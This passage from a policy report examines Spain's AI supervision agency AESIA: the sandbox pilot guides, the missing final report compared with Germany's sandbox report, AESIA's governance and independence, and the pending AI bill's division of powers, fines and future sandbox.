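A company can also add its own measures. During the pilot, SEDIA decided whether to accept them. The manual requires validation by "the corresponding institution" but does not name one for companies outside the pilot. A company working alone can therefore produce a useful list of gaps, but nobody checks whether its self-assessment is too lenient.

### Status and revisions

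The guides are not binding, and a provider who follows them gets no presumption of conformity. They are meant to help companies until harmonised standards exist. AESIA expects them to remain useful afterwards, because it thinks the standards will mostly define what a company must achieve, while the guides explain how to do it. That may be optimistic, since the risk-management guide already names a draft European standard, prEN 18228, as part of the future basis for this work, and AESIA will have to revise the guide if the final standard takes a different approach.

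AESIA published the guides six months before the pilot closed. On SEDIA's original schedule of twelve to thirteen months, about a third of the programme still remained. The guides therefore probably contain little from the final phases, which included the simulated conformity assessment and post-market monitoring.

AESIA had promised to update the guides after the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, and that approval came in July 2026. In June, both AESIA's web page *Resources for using AI* (2025) and a compilation by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) still listed the update as pending. No revised edition appears to have followed, so the guides are not a reliable source for the deadlines for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed.

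### The missing report and the German comparison

The final report required by the decree does not appear to be public. The ministry said in December 2025 that the guides contained the pilot's conclusions, and in August 2026 it again said it had shared the results through them. At the closing event, AESIA promised to publish and circulate more guidance on good practice.

The guides are a poor substitute for the report. They cover what companies should do, but not which requirements the twelve systems failed at first, what the providers changed, how long it took or which questions SEDIA could not answer. Other governments planning a sandbox and the people writing the standards need that information.

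Germany published such an account after a much smaller exercise. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) is the final report on a simulated sandbox that the German network regulator ran with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. Two medical device companies took part in the project, which started in May 2025 and lasted seven months. The report, published in April 2026, is only 13 pages long.

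The organisers acknowledge the project's limits. Nobody carried out technical tests, because both products were at an early stage and had no legally compliant test data. The companies' main difficulty was the overlap between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law. The organisers also found that companies often expect more than a sandbox can offer, since the authority can explain its expectations but cannot act as their lawyer. Some questions remained unresolved, including how an authority can use what it learns from one company to help others without distorting competition.

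The Bundesnetzagentur and its partners also propose stricter selection of participants. A sandbox would take only cases with a fundamental legal uncertainty that other companies share and that a lawyer could not simply clear up. A general need for advice would not be enough. By that standard, Herta and Airbus were among Spain's strongest choices, so the lack of published findings about them is especially unfortunate.

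Spain was more open about its selection. It named its participants and published scores and reasons for rejection, while the German report does not name either company. Spain also produced far more practical material for providers. But the German report, though short, gives other authorities a better idea of what went wrong.

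## AESIA: its founding, powers and work so far

Spain founded AESIA early, on the basis of a draft AI Act, and then took years to give it a director, offices and legal powers. As of summer 2026, parliament had not yet passed the law that would let the agency impose fines. AESIA published the guides for the sandbox pilot, which SEDIA ran.

### From the budget law to A Coruña

The plan to create AESIA dates from Spain's budget law for 2022, which parliament passed in December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to the preamble of AESIA's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), the budget law authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency. The start-up law of December 2022 then provided the legal basis for the agency, and it also underpins the sandbox decree.

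The government chose AESIA's location before the agency existed. It invited candidates to host the agency under a policy of spreading state bodies around the country, and picked A Coruña, in Galicia, on 5 December 2022. One criterion was a suitable, equipped building, and the city council offered La Terraza, which became the agency's seat.

The Council of Ministers approved AESIA's statute on 22 August 2023 under an urgent procedure. The preamble refers to the proposed AI Act, which would have required each member state to designate a "national supervisory authority". The final Act instead requires each state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the notified bodies. Spain had therefore designed AESIA for a single-supervisor model that the EU later dropped.

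The statute allowed three months, until early December 2023, to set up AESIA's governing council, which was to appoint the director at its first meeting. The first director was appointed in June 2024, when the agency was only starting its activities, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The offices followed in February 2025, two months before the pilot's tests began. By September 2026 AESIA had a new director, whom Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) names as Alberto Gago.

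### Who controls the agency

AESIA has its own legal personality and assets, but it belongs to the digital ministry through SEDIA. The secretary of state who heads SEDIA is also AESIA's president, so the same official promotes AI, was responsible for the pilot and chairs the supervisor.

The governing council has nine members:

- the president;
- the director;
- four representatives of the digital ministry;
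- one representative of the finance ministry;
- one representative of the industry ministry;
- one AI expert, whom two advisory bodies propose jointly.

The president and the four ministry representatives form a majority, and the president has the casting vote in a tie. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The director runs the agency from day to day but reports to the president and must follow guidelines from the ministry. The statute sets no term of office for the director and does not limit the grounds for dismissal.

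Under AESIA's statute, a four-year management contract sets the agency's objectives, resources and maximum number of staff. The digital and finance ministries approve the contract together. Until parliament approves a budget for AESIA, the ministry pays its expenses. Only civil servants may exercise public powers, so AESIA cannot hire an engineer from industry as an inspector on an employment contract.

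### What the statute asks AESIA to do

The statute directs AESIA to supervise AI systems, advise and train organisations, promote sandboxes and help courts that ask for technical support. It also directs the agency to create a voluntary certification scheme, with a quality seal and annual prizes, and to stimulate the market for innovative AI. Health and labour authorities keep their existing responsibilities.

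Two departments share most of this work. One handles sandboxes and AI in public administration. The other handles certification, training and supervision, and also investigates possible offences. A legal division then assesses the file, and the director decides the penalty.

The statute treats private and public users of AI differently. Before the AI Act entered into force, AESIA could examine a private company's system but could only issue a non-binding opinion on whether its use should continue. For public bodies, the statute provides for binding reports on whether a system may start or stay in operation.

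AESIA may also inspect and impose penalties as EU law provides. This wording causes much of the confusion about its current powers.

### AESIA's part in the pilot and its advice abroad

When the government approved the sandbox decree in November 2023, AESIA had a statute but no director. The decree put SEDIA in charge of the pilot. AESIA helped with the later verification and published the guides.

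*El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's announcement of the AI bill, describes the sandbox pilot as the ministry's initiative and says AESIA will operate the future national sandbox. Secondary accounts often describe the pilot as AESIA's own. This is an easy mistake to make because the guides are on AESIA's website, AESIA's president is the head of SEDIA, and AESIA's statute mentions sandboxes.

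AESIA has also begun to advise other governments. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). The visit was part of a European project to improve how all three countries, Spain included, implement the AI Act. esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026) reported that AESIA shared its experience of applying the law, with an emphasis on responsible innovation and legal certainty. Spain has practical experience to offer from the guides and the pilot, but much less experience of enforcement.

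### Whether AESIA can fine anyone

The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but it requires each member state to adopt its own rules on penalties, and Spain was still preparing them. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) nevertheless states that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since that month.

The government's account contradicts the press claim. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital explains that under Spanish law, a public body can impose penalties only if a law defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure. AESIA's statute is only a royal decree. The preamble to the AI bill, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), adds that only a law can give an authority the power to impose penalties.

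The government's reading is more convincing than the press's. The AI Act applies directly in Spain and already contains prohibitions and maximum fines, but Spain still lacks a penalty procedure and a legal division of the work among its authorities. If AESIA fined a company before the bill became law, the company would have strong grounds to challenge the fine. Meanwhile, AESIA can give advice, publish guidance and carry out the supervision its statute allows.

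The bill has moved slowly. The government approved a preliminary draft in March 2025, announced an urgent procedure and took public comments until 26 March, according to esmartcity.es (2025). It approved the final bill fourteen months later, on 26 May 2026. On 8 June the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, sent the bill to the economy committee, with amendments due by 30 June. The bill was still with the committee in August, according to a background file by Congreso de los Diputados. Parts of it have the status of an organic law, so it needs an absolute majority in the lower house.

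The government says in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026) that Spain was the first European country with an AI supervision agency. But Germany had a law implementing the AI Act, including penalties, by 28 July 2026. Spain's delay in passing its own matters less for high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027, than for the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025.

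### How the bill divides the work

The bill would give AESIA the largest share of supervision, but several other authorities would have their own areas.

| Authority | Main areas under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, most emotion recognition, transparency duties, and bans on manipulation and social scoring |
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Most facial recognition and other remote biometric identification outside policing and justice; migration and border control |
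| General Council of the Judiciary | Policing, justice, and biometric systems used in either |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator CNMV | Credit scoring by the financial firms each supervises |
| Insurance directorate | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices |

AESIA would also supervise AI intended to influence elections, although this power would start later. It would handle any case the law assigned to no other authority. The bill leaves out general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises them.

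Only five of the pilot's twelve systems clearly fall under AESIA's supervision: the two employment systems, the two in critical infrastructure and the one for emergency calls in Galicia. Product authorities would supervise the medical devices and machinery. The AEPD would supervise Herta's facial recognition if a stadium operator used it, and the judiciary's council would supervise it if the police did.

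This arrangement places each system under an authority that knows the field, but the authorities may interpret the same requirement differently. To reduce that risk, the bill would create a joint commission chaired by AESIA, though its decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or independent authorities such as the AEPD. An authority whose decision affects another's responsibilities would also have to ask the other for its opinion, which would be due within ten working days.

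Under the bill, if a product authority tells AESIA that it lacks the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA takes over until that authority is ready. This could leave AESIA with many of the hardest technical cases, and it would need staff for work whose volume it cannot predict.

The division of work has critics. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried the AEPD, the country's highest data protection authority, and quoted a call for society to be vigilant. The AEPD has a direct interest in the bill, which would expand its work and make it share supervision of many AI systems that process personal data.

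### Complaints, inspections and fines

Anyone could complain about a suspected breach through a single contact point at AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the responsible authority. A complaint would not make the person a party to any penalty proceedings, so a job applicant who reported a hiring tool would have no automatic right to take part in the case against the company.

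Supervisors could order laboratory tests, and the provider would pay for them if they revealed a breach. In urgent cases, before opening penalty proceedings, supervisors could take temporary measures lasting up to three months, such as stopping sales or disabling a system.

The bill divides offences into three levels. Using a banned practice or failing to report a serious incident would be very serious. Most breaches of the rules for high-risk systems would be serious, and giving an authority incomplete answers would be minor. The highest fines would reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, while fines for minor offences would reach €500,000 or 0.5%.

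Companies could get two 25% discounts, one for admitting responsibility and one for paying before the final decision. With both, a company facing a proposed fine of €1 million could pay €500,000. It would have to give up its administrative appeal, and it would lose the discount if it later went to court. For minor offences, a company that admitted the breach and corrected everything on time would receive only an unpublished warning.

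Public bodies would not pay fines. If a private company and a public university both used banned software to read their employees' emotions, the company could be fined millions, but the university would receive a reprimand and an order to stop. The AI Act lets member states exempt public bodies in this way, and fining them mostly moves money between public budgets. But the exemption leaves publicity and corrective orders as the main pressure on the institutions that decide on benefits, policing and asylum.

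### The next sandbox

Article 11 of the bill would make AESIA responsible for the sandbox that the AI Act requires every member state to have by August 2027. Other supervisors could create additional sandboxes, but only in their own areas. Each sandbox would have to involve the authorities that make policy in the field and, where relevant, those that protect fundamental rights. The bill would also repeal the 2023 decree that set up the pilot.

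The preamble gives a good reason for allowing only supervisors to run sandboxes. Companies join to learn how the law applies to them, so the advice should match what the authority will later enforce. In the pilot, SEDIA gave the advice, although other bodies would supervise the products. Under the bill, AESIA could advise a company on its recruitment tool and later supervise that company.

AESIA might hesitate to find fault with a product it had helped to improve. The authority in charge of each sandbox would have to publish annual reports and send them to the EU's AI bodies, and publication offers some protection against this risk. Because the reports would be due every year, a gap like the pilot's missing final report would be easier to notice.

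### The AEPD acts first

While AESIA waits for its powers, the AEPD is already using data protection law against risky uses of AI. On 23 September 2026, it announced a warning to a company considering an AI tool to screen and assess CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). On 6 October, it announced warnings to two town councils over planned video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026).

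These were warnings about plans, not fines for completed breaches, but they show that high-risk systems are still regulated while the AI Act's high-risk duties are delayed. A company that screens CVs processes personal data, so the AEPD could intervene more than a year before the AI Act's requirements apply to CV-screening tools.

Under the bill, AESIA would supervise the CV tool's compliance with the AI Act, while the AEPD would continue to apply data protection law to it. The company could face questions about bias from both agencies. The town councils' supervisor would depend on what their cameras did. The judiciary's council would supervise facial recognition for policing, whereas software that only counted cars might not be high-risk.

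### Specialised, but not yet independent

The case for a specialised supervisor is strong because engineers who can test AI systems are scarce, and a single agency can use them across many fields. Companies would also get more consistent answers. The bill partly reflects this argument by letting AESIA help authorities that lack expertise.

AESIA could have these advantages without belonging to the ministry that promotes AI. In June 2026, for example, Ireland's government proposed a specialised AI office as an independent statutory body, according to Congreso de los Diputados. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, and AESIA's statute promises "technical independence" and full autonomy. The appointment rules weaken that promise because the ministry controls a majority of the council that can dismiss the director.

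The government promotes ALIA, a Spanish-language AI model. If AESIA found that a recruitment tool built on ALIA discriminated against women, the agency's director would have to act against a product that showcases the ministry's own policy, without the protection of a fixed term. The director might well act properly, but the statute gives the public little reason to count on that.

The AI Act requires supervisors of AI in policing, migration and justice to be particularly independent. The bill's preamble cites this as a reason for choosing the AEPD and the judiciary's council in those fields. The bill also delays AESIA's powers over election systems until a reform of the agency takes effect. The government thus accepts that AESIA's present structure is unsuitable for some of the most sensitive work.

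The promised reform would answer most of the criticism. It would turn AESIA into a different type of public body, free from outside instructions, with a transparent appointment process, fixed terms, limited grounds for dismissal and sufficient resources. The preamble describes a six-month limit for adapting the agency, but the provision itself only requires the government to promote the necessary legislation within six months. AESIA would be able to fine companies from the day after the law's publication, while SEDIA's head still chaired the agency.
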